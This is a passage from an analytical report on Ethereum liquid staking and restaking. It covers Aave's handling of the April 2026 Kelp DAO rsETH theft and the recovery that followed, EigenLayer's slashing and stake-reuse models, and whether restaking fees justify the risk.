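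The limit also depends on what the operator borrows. In April 2025 Aave liquidated dollar loans against Lido's token once the debt reached 81% of the collateral's value, so an operator borrowing dollars had to leave at least 19% of that value unborrowed. It could instead borrow ETH worth 93% of the collateral and, like the seller in the earlier model, convert it into dollars before attacking.

Liquidation protects lenders less well from a large slashing than from a gradual fall in the value of collateral, partly because Ethereum imposes the correlation penalty about 18 days after the offence. The redemption rate that Aave uses would not reflect the penalty until then, but traders would mark the token down at once. *Staking Penalties* models an extreme case in which faulty software run by a quarter of all validators produces contradictory votes and Lido loses 15% of its stake. Anybody could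 then buy one stETH for about 0.85 ETH, borrow 0.93 ETH against it and keep the difference. The paper projects at least $824 million of liquidations and $48 million of bad debt, meaning loans that the collateral no longer covers. It describes the case as extremely unlikely, since every safeguard against double signing would have to fail at once.

To prevent such abuse, Aave relies on a group called the Guardian, which can freeze a market if five of its nine members agree. The Guardian faced a similar test in April 2026, though the cause was a theft.

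### The Kelp DAO theft

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a liquid token for ETH that is staked and then pledged again as security for other services. To let people use rsETH on other blockchains, Kelp locked some of it in a vault on Ethereum and issued copies there, each a claim on one rsETH in the vault. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, an attacker got the vault to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records that the vault's balance dropped from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

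The attacker did not try to sell most of the 116,500 rsETH, which made up about 18% of the supply. Delphi Digital points out that the market for the token was illiquid. Within minutes the attacker had split the tokens among seven addresses, and deposited 89,567 of them, worth about $221 million at Aave's price, on Aave's Ethereum and Arbitrum markets. The attacker borrowed 82,650 ETH in tokenised form and 821 of Lido's wrapped stETH tokens against them, worth about $193 million in all. The largest loan was 52,460 ETH against 53,000 rsETH, or 92.5% of the collateral's value, just inside the limit.

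The Defiant put Aave's bad debt at roughly $196 million. U.Today's *Massive $290 Million Hack Hits Ethereum and Arbitrum* reported that the attacker held more than 106,400 ETH in total, worth nearly $250 million. That total would include money the attacker raised outside Aave, through Compound, another lending market, and by selling some of the rsETH on exchanges.

On Aave the attacker borrowed 87 cents on the dollar against its tokens, in a currency that anybody would accept. It had no reason to repay, because it had paid nothing for the collateral and so lost nothing by giving up the 13% cushion. The lenders were left with rsETH, whose value no one yet knew. After Kelp recovered 40,373 rsETH for the vault, there were still 112,204 more copies on other blockchains than tokens backing them. Kelp had to decide whether to spread that loss over all holders of rsETH or leave it with the holders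 of copies.

The episode is direct evidence that a borrower can borrow sound assets against doubtful collateral before a lending market can react. An operator that knew its stake was about to be slashed would have the same advantage over its lenders. But the episode is not evidence that liquid staking has tempted anyone to attack Ethereum. The thief had no stake, ran no validators and broke no staking rule, and neither Aave's report nor the press coverage mentions a slashing. Kelp's deposits remained on Ethereum throughout, and Aave concluded that they still fully backed the rsETH there. The failure was in the accounting for copies of rsETH on other chains. A thief could have done the same with any widely accepted collateral.

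### The freeze and the run on lenders' deposits

The Guardian began freezing the rsETH markets at 18:52 UTC, 77 minutes after the theft, according to Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026). The freeze blocked new rsETH deposits and new borrowing against rsETH, which limited further damage but could not reverse the loans already made.

Lenders of ETH had reason to withdraw before others did, because whoever still had deposits in the pool would share the loss if the loans went bad. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* found that withdrawals and loans had emptied the pool about seven hours before the Guardian froze ETH borrowing as well. (Glassnode dates that second freeze to early on 19 April, while Aave's report dates it to 20 April.) According to Delphi Digital, some lenders who could not withdraw their ETH borrowed dollar tokens against it, which drained those pools too. By the time of Aave's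 report, the ETH pools on five blockchains each had less than $20 left to pay out.

High interest is supposed to end a shortage like this by attracting new lenders and pushing borrowers to repay. Aave instead chose to leave lenders waiting, cutting the top rate for ETH on four networks from between 8.5% and 10.5% to 3% and making a similar cut in the main market a day later. In a pool full of loops, the normal top rate would have used up honest borrowers' cushions in about 100 days, as the earlier table shows, and liquidating them could have created more bad debt. At 3%, the same cushion lasts about four years.

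Its report estimated the bad debt for each choice open to Kelp. If every rsETH holder shared the loss, each token would lose about 15% of its value. That is more than twice the cushion on a fully drawn loan, so honest borrowers, like the attacker, would owe more than their collateral was worth, and Aave's bad debt would come to $123.7 million. If only the copies on other blockchains lost value, each would be worth about 26% of its former price, and the bad debt would reach $230.1 million. Most of the difference arises because a shared loss uses up the cushion on every loan, whereas a concentrated loss leaves the cushions on Ethereum untouched. Lenders on the Mantle network would have lost 71% of the ETH they had deposited.

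Several of those lenders objected in replies to the report. One had deposited ETH on Arbitrum, had never used rsETH and did not know how Kelp issued it. Such lenders, like the savers who bought an agent's bond in the earlier example, bear the loss even though they did not choose the borrower and were not paid to monitor it.

### A bond that its owners tried to withdraw

Aave did pay some lenders to take such losses. Lenders can earn extra by staking their deposits in a reserve called Umbrella, and Aave's program automatically destroys part of the reserve if a market has bad debt. Stakers must wait 20 days to withdraw their ETH and then have two days to do so, which makes the stake much like a bond with a detection window.

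The ETH reserve held 23,507 ETH, worth $54 million. If all rsETH holders had shared the loss, it would have covered a little under 60% of the bad debt on Ethereum. It did not cover other blockchains. By 20 April, owners of 18,922 ETH, 80% of the reserve, had already started the wait to withdraw. If Kelp took more than 20 days to recognise the loss, most of the money could be gone before anyone was entitled to seize it.

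Aave's service providers proposed pausing the reserve. A pause of more than 22 days would make every pending withdrawal expire, so the whole reserve would remain available. It would also switch off automatic slashing and leave Aave's token holders to vote on whether to use the reserve. Some users called the pause a breach of the terms on which people had staked, and warned that it would make the reserve harder to fill in future. Others defended it, arguing that Kelp and its suppliers had caused the loss and should pay first.

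Both sides had a point about locks. A fixed 20-day wait is too short if establishing the loss takes longer, but a lock that the other party can extend after the event can cost the owner more than its stated length implies. For an owner that could earn 100% a year elsewhere, adding a 22-day pause to the original 20-day wait would raise the cost of leaving from about 3.7% of the deposit to about 7.7%.

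### Recovery in May

The recovery depended on people overriding the programs. On 20 April a council that can intervene in the Arbitrum network froze 30,766 ETH, about $71 million, that the attacker still held there. Also counting the rsETH that Kelp had recovered and the value of the attacker's collateral beyond its debts, Aave's *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update* estimated that 87,955 ETH was recovered or recoverable, 54% of the original shortfall. DeFi United, a coalition of crypto organisations, set out to raise the remaining 75,081 ETH or so. By early May it had pledges of more than $320 million, the largest being Arbitrum's frozen ETH, according to ForkLog (2026).

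The attacker's loans were a separate problem because Aave's price for rsETH had not changed. Its rules still treated the loans as sound, so nobody could liquidate them. Aave's voters approved a temporary price change that put the loans into deficit, as The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* reported. On 6 May Aave seized all 89,567 rsETH and then restored the price. Compound recovered another 17,426, bringing the total to 106,993 rsETH, about 95% of the missing backing. The coalition was to cover the remaining 5,200 or so. A New York court had blocked Arbitrum from releasing the frozen ETH but later let Arbitrum's voters decide whether to transfer it to Aave for the recovery.

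If the coalition paid as planned, its donors absorbed most of a loss that would otherwise have fallen on Aave's reserve and lenders. Lenders still went without their money for weeks. On 18 May, a month after the theft, borrowers still had all the ETH lenders had supplied on Mantle, although holders could redeem rsETH again. The rescue also relied on the attacker leaving the collateral where Aave could seize it, and on the seized rsETH having value because it could replace the missing backing. If Ethereum had instead destroyed the stake behind the tokens through slashing, seizing them would have recovered nothing.

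Lenders can reduce that risk by capping how much of each token they accept. One user who replied to Aave's report put the cap for rsETH at 530,000 tokens, when the total supply before the theft was about 630,000. A cap that high could not have stopped the attacker, who deposited 17% of that amount. A cap of 20,000 would have limited loans against rsETH to about $46 million, but it would also have greatly reduced how much honest holders could borrow. After the theft, Coin Insider reported that Aave was moving towards stricter collateral standards.

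## EigenLayer: one stake pledged to several services

Kelp DAO had restaked the ETH behind its token, so the same ETH secured both Ethereum and other services. The largest restaking system is EigenLayer, now part of a platform named EigenCloud. An operator that sells its claim to a stake, or borrows against it, shifts the loss from forfeiting that stake to somebody else. Restaking can weaken deterrence even when the operator bears the whole loss, because an operator that cheats several services at once has only one stake to forfeit.

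### From deposit to withdrawal

Some services need operators with money at stake. A bridge, for example, moves tokens between blockchains, and its operators might be able to steal them. According to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained*, it is slow and expensive for a new service to recruit its own operators and capital. EigenLayer lets the service rent stake that people have already locked up.

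To restake a validator's 32 ETH, its owner sets the validator's withdrawal address to an EigenLayer contract. Owners of stETH and similar tokens can deposit those instead. Owners then delegate their stake to an operator, which chooses which services to work for and runs their software.

Each service sets its own tasks, pay and slashable offences. It might pay operators to report prices accurately, or to store a copy of some data and produce it on request. EigenLayer holds the right to withdraw the staked ETH, as Consensys' *What is EigenLayer?* explains, so it can enforce a penalty by withholding whatever a service has slashed. An owner who wants to leave must wait through an escrow period, which leaves time to detect offences, according to BlockEden.xyz's blog.

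The operator may own none of the stake, in which case its exposure share is zero. The examples below assume the most favorable case, in which the operator owns everything it pledges.

Liquid restaking tokens add another party, a company such as Kelp or ether.fi. It collects ETH, stakes it, chooses the operators and services, and gives depositors a token they can sell without waiting for the escrow to end. *The risks of LRTs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, likens delegation to lending, with the staker lending tokens to an operator who pays interest and keeps the remaining profit. With a liquid restaking token, the lender often does not know which services the operator has committed to.

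### Three services, one stake

Suppose an operator pledges the same stake of 100 to three services and could steal 50 from each. Stealing from one service would bring in 50 and lose the operator its stake of 100. Taken alone, each service therefore has a collateral ratio of 2 and looks safe. If the operator steals from all three before any of them can prove it, it gains 150 and still loses only 100, so the combined ratio is 0.67.

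Consensys wrote that all the ETH on EigenLayer could, in principle, secure every service on it if the restakers chose to. That is correct for a theft from one service, but an operator who steals from several collects the combined gains while risking the same stake. A lower exposure share weakens deterrence further. If the operator owned 30 of the 100, even a single theft would be profitable.

Real services spread their work among many operators, and an attack succeeds only if enough of them join in. Let G be what attackers could take from a service, T the total stake pledged to it, and θ the share of that stake an attack needs. The attackers must then put θT at risk. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025), in *Elastic Restaking Networks*, trace the standard safety condition to EigenLayer's own first model, in which operators pledged their whole stake to each service. In that setting it reduces to a sum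 over the services an operator works for:

G₁/(θ₁T₁) + G₂/(θ₂T₂) + … ≤ 1.

Each term is the fraction of the operator's stake that one service "uses up". If every operator's sum is at most 1, no group of operators can gain from an attack. Suppose operators with a combined stake of 600 all serve the same services, each service could lose 50, and attacking a service takes a third of the stake. Each service then uses up 50/200, or a quarter. Four services bring the sum to exactly 1. With a fifth, operators with a stake of 200 could steal 250 by attacking all five.

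A network can fail this condition and still be safe, for instance if its services have few operators in common. An exact check of safety is much harder. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that finding a profitable attack is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. A service can look up how much stake its own operators have pledged, but it may be unable to work out whether the whole network is safe.

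### How a loss spreads

With four services and 600 staked, the example has no margin. If a software fault destroys 6 of the stake, operators holding a third of the remainder could steal 200 and forfeit only 198. Any other services they worked for would also lose that stake as backing, so a further attack might become profitable, and then another.

Durvasula and Roughgarden, whose model Bar-Zur and Eyal extend, worked out how far such a cascade can go when there is a safety buffer. Let b be the buffer, so that every possible attack costs at least 1+b times what it would bring in. If an accident destroys D of the stake and attackers then sacrifice a further B, the limit follows in three steps:

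- The attackers must gain at least B, or the attack would not pay.
- Before the accident, they and the owners of the stake it destroyed could have carried out the same attack at a cost of B + D.
- The buffer guarantees that B + D was at least (1+b)B, so B can be no larger than D/b.

The total loss is therefore at most D(1 + 1/b). This bound also holds for a long cascade, because Durvasula and Roughgarden show that any chain of attacks after a loss is equivalent to a single combined attack. In their example, the buffer is 10%, an accident destroys 0.1% of all stake, and the final loss cannot exceed 1.1%. The table applies the same formula to other buffers.

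| Buffer | Largest total loss after an accident destroys 0.1% |
|---|---|
| None | Possibly the entire stake |
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

The first few per cent of buffer give most of the protection, and a 10% buffer costs little compared with the damage it prevents. However, somebody has to maintain it across the whole network. In *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024), Chitra and Pai object that the buffer one service needs can depend on any number of other services it has no control over. Durvasula and Roughgarden also give conditions that protect a particular service or group of services.

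Chitra and Pai propose paying operators enough that they move stake to the services that need it after a shock, which limits the shock's spread without a large buffer. Bar-Zur and Eyal doubt that operators could always move stake in time, because a blockchain may be congested and attackers may censor transactions.

All these results assume that whoever controls the stake bears its loss. If operators own a tenth of what they pledge, a 10% buffer disappears, because an attack that forfeits stake worth 1.1 times its gain would cost the operators only 0.11 times the gain.

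### One slice for one service

In EigenLayer's original model, any service could slash an operator's entire delegated stake, and a committee could veto a slashing that looked wrong. Under the system that went live on 17 April 2025, an operator assigns shares of its delegated stake to particular services, and the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Only the service that receives a share can slash it. EigenLayer calls stake assigned this way "unique stake". The table uses the earlier example of an operator with a stake of 100 and three services, each worth 50 to a thief. It assumes that each service pays 1% a year on the stake it can slash.

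| How the operator pledges 100 | Each service can seize | Gain from robbing one | Gain from robbing all it serves | Fees a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to all three | 100 | −50 | +50 | 3 |
| A third to each | 33.3 | +16.7 | +50 | 1 |
| Half to each of two | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Assigning slices restores deterrence for any service whose slice is large enough. A stake of 100 still cannot deter thefts totalling 150, but slicing exposes the shortage. A slice of 33.3 is clearly too small to protect a service, whereas three services that share the full 100 each appear to have a comfortable margin. To serve all three safely, the operator needs slightly more than 150. The operator also loses two thirds of its fees, because each unit of stake now earns one fee instead of three.

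Slices also limit the damage when a buggy or malicious service slashes an operator that did nothing wrong, because the service can now take only the slice that the operator assigned to it. This limit matters more than it did because the veto committee is gone, anyone can launch a service, and, according to CoinLab, nobody reviews the penalty rules a service writes. Wrongful slashing also weakens deterrence, since if an honest operator loses its stake with probability w and a cheat loses it with probability p, the expected loss that deters cheating falls from pSd to (p−w)Sd.

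No two EigenLayer services can slash the same slice, but Ethereum can still slash that ETH under its own rules, so an attack on Ethereum by a third of all stake could leave a service with nothing to seize. Slashing by a service can also weaken Ethereum. EigenLayer decides where a validator's ETH goes after withdrawal, but Ethereum counts that ETH as voting stake until the validator exits. An owner whose slices had all been slashed would then control votes backed by ETH it could no longer recover, and its exposure share on Ethereum would be close to zero.

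EigenLayer also suggested that services consider an operator's total stake along with the part they can slash. Bar-Zur and Eyal see little benefit in this, since an attacker can inflate its total with borrowed money.

### Whether some reuse can be safe

Bar-Zur and Eyal argue that EigenLayer went too far in trying to end the reuse of stake. In their "elastic" design, an operator may pledge somewhat more stake than it has. If one service slashes the stake pledged to it, the operator's remaining stake stretches to cover its pledges to the others.

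Suppose an operator with a stake of 180 secures three services worth 50 each, and risks losing everything it pledged to any service it robs. Someone outside the network may bribe the operator to attack. The table shows the smallest bribe that would make an attack profitable, first in normal conditions and then after a faulty service has wrongly seized everything pledged to it.

| Pledge to each service | Smallest bribe, normally | Smallest bribe, after one faulty service |
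|---|---|---|
| 60 (separate slices) | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 30 | 0 |
| 180 (whole stake to each) | 30 | No stake left |

If the operator pledges 70 to each service, robbing one costs it 70 for a gain of 50, and robbing all three costs its whole stake of 180 for a gain of 150. If a faulty service takes its 70, the operator still has 110 to forfeit, more than the 100 it could steal from the other two. Pledging a total of 210 against a stake of 180 is safer than pledging separate slices in normal conditions and no worse after a fault. Larger pledges raise the normal margin slightly further but remove the protection against a fault.

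These figures illustrate the argument of *Elastic Restaking Networks*, whose own calculations cover many operators and attack thresholds. In some of these, one network that secures both Ethereum and other services is more robust than two separate networks with the same total stake, the reverse of what critics of restaking had feared. Bar-Zur and Eyal also design a reward rule that steers operators towards a target amount of stake reuse. The best amount depends on how many services are likely to fail and how much a thief could take from each, and nobody has good estimates of either.

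Operators can also split their stake among several identities, then attack with only some of them or with all of them. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) proves that no single slashing rule can remove the advantage of splitting in both cases. On Ethereum, splitting a stake makes little difference to a validator's chances of being chosen for a task, but with several services and partial penalties it can change what an attack costs.

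### The slashing record

Jaupi reports in *Ethereum Liquid Restaking Sector Slumps as Incentives Dry Up* that EigenLayer's deposits peaked at 5.4 million ETH in June 2024. Slashing went live ten months later, so at the peak no service could have seized any of that ETH, and the stake provided no deterrent.

There is little evidence that anyone has since lost money this way. The Italian report *Ether.fi abbandona EigenLayer*, from Webeconomia, lists "real penalties" after the 2025 change among the causes of restaking's decline, but it names no slashed operator, service or amount. The Defiant's *ether.fi Removes Restaking From weETH, Nearing A Full EigenLayer Exit* doesn't mention slashing. The Kelp DAO theft damaged confidence in restaking, but it went through a bridge that relied on a single verifier, as Protos' *LayerZero has lost a dozen partnerships this year* explains. If no operator has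 been caught and slashed, we can infer little about deterrence, since the record would look the same whether operators were honest, services had little worth stealing, or nobody was checking.

### Deposits leave

EigenLayer's deposits reached $22.06 billion on 14 August 2025. A year later they were worth $5.10 billion, a fall of 77%, according to figures The Defiant took from DefiLlama, a site that tracks deposits. Much of the drop came from the price of ETH, which had fallen to $1,906. At that price, $5.10 billion is about 2.7 million ETH, about two fifths less than the 4.4 million Jaupi counted in the slump that followed December 2024. The comparison is approximate because people also deposit other tokens.

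Deposits have since held steady when measured in ETH. InsideBitcoins' *Restaking protocols by Value Locked* recorded $6.22 billion on 20 October 2026, when ETH traded at $2,405. Basis Desk's *EIGEN Falls 48% as EigenCloud Collateral Drops to $4.52B* (2026), an AI-written news item, reported $4.52 billion on 18 November, with ETH at $1,741. Both amounts equal about 2.6 million ETH, so the 28.5% fall that Basis Desk reported over those four weeks came almost entirely from the drop in ETH's price.

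The largest departure was ether.fi, which had grown quickly in 2024 by combining staking and restaking in one token, weETH. In August 2026 it announced that weETH would become an ordinary liquid staking token. By then, according to its documentation, less than 1% of its assets were still on EigenLayer, down from about half in early 2026, and it planned to remove the last technical link by the end of the year. Half of ether.fi's stake in early 2026 was probably between 0.9 and 1.4 million ETH, so its withdrawal could account for more than half of EigenLayer's decline in ETH terms.

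ether.fi's chief executive, Mike Silagadze, gave a commercial reason, which Webeconomia reports: restaking offered no significant returns and stakers saw it as risky. The company also had other plans. Silagadze told CoinDesk (2025) that staking had been a way to gain deposits and users, and that the goal was a bank-like service with payment cards.

Other restaking companies shrank. CoinDesk reported that Renzo, another issuer of liquid restaking tokens, went from 1 million ETH to 378,000 between July 2024 and March 2025. Symbiotic, a rival to EigenLayer, held $2.70 billion in December 2024 and $342.8 million in August 2026. The Defiant links the sector's decline to the end of "points" and airdrops, promotions that rewarded depositors with new tokens. These rewards may have been worth far more than the fees services paid, but they later lost value. EigenLayer's token, EIGEN, fell from $5.65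 in December 2024 to $0.18 in August 2026.

### Whether the fees paid for the risk

In early September 2026, restaking systems held about $10 billion and generated about $100,000 a week in fees, according to Webeconomia. Ordinary staking, with $52 billion, generated $27 million a week. Over 52 weeks, that comes to

- $5.2 million on $10 billion, or 0.05% a year, for restaking;
- $1.4 billion on $52 billion, or 2.7% a year, for ordinary staking.

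The staking figure agrees with a report by the asset manager Bitwise, cited in BTC-ECHO's *Rekord-Staking bei Ethereum*, which found that the yield fell from 2.81% to 2.63% in the third quarter of 2026. The 0.05% figure for restaking may be low. On 20 October InsideBitcoins listed daily fees of $24,020 for EigenCloud, equivalent to 0.14% a year on its deposits, though one day's fees are a small sample. Restaking 32 ETH would add 0.017 to 0.045 ETH a year to the 0.86 ETH that the validator already earns.

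If a service would destroy the entire pledged stake after an offence, fees of 0.05% cover the owner's expected loss only if this happens less than once in about 1,900 years of operation, and fees of 0.14% only if it happens less than once in about 700 years. Ethereum's slashing record up to late 2023 implies a rate of at least one in 7,500 validator-years, and probably two or three times that because most validators joined late. An operator slashed at that rate would cause expected losses smaller than the fees.

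That comparison makes restaking look better than it is, however. Ethereum's software has had years of use, while each service brings new software, its own penalty rules and more contracts that might contain bugs. The owner's only added income has to make up for all these added risks.

For owners with profitable uses for their money, the loss from the escrow alone would exceed the fees. If the escrow lasts two weeks and the stake earns its usual rewards throughout, an owner who could double their money in a year loses about 2.5% of the deposit by waiting. Fees of 0.05% a year would take almost 50 years to make that up.

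The 0.05% average covers all deposits, including stake that no operator has assigned to a service. Unassigned stake earns no service fees, and no service can slash it, so assigned stake earns more than 0.05% on average and bears more of the risk. Even so, these figures give no reason to think the typical restaker earned enough to justify the risk of a new kind of loss or the work of checking for one.

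### The case for restaking

Defenders of restaking point to the savings for services. Fortune's *EigenLayer is opening new doors for Ethereum* (2024) reports that without restaking, an application that needs its own stakers has to launch its own token, which is hard for a start-up. A service that wanted $50 million of ETH locked up for its use alone would have to offer owners at least the 2.7% they could earn from staking, or $1.35 million a year. At a restaking fee of about 0.05%, it would pay about $26,000. That fee could still compensate owners fairly if the added risk is tiny.

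The Blockworks opinion piece *The risks of restaking are extremely overrated* accepts that restaking has technical risks but considers them vastly overblown. It argues that staking competes with other ways of earning a return on ETH, so extra income from restaking could attract more stake and make Ethereum safer. Staking has since grown without that help. Bitwise counted a record 43.8 million ETH staked at the end of September 2026, nearly 36% of the supply, after a year in which restaking shrank.

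Silagadze still expects restaking to return in some form and thinks it was "a bit too early". Eigen Labs, EigenLayer's developer, has laid off a quarter of its staff and turned to verifiable computing, which lets customers check that a program ran correctly. When it announced the cuts, the company said AI software developers were increasing demand for verifiable computing, according to Blockworks' *Eigen Labs lays off 25% of employees, turns focus to EigenCloud*. If that demand grows, services would pay more for stake, and owners could earn enough to justify the risk. Webeconomia reports that few services are in production so far and that they generate negligible fees.

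ether.fi's customers can still choose restaking through a separate token, weETHs, which is built on Symbiotic. In August 2026 it had attracted about $18 million, roughly half a percent of ether.fi's deposits. Part of that money now backs a loan. A firm called M11 Credit borrows against it, and the proceeds finance the broker FalconX. If M11 Credit defaults, holders of weETHs may pay.
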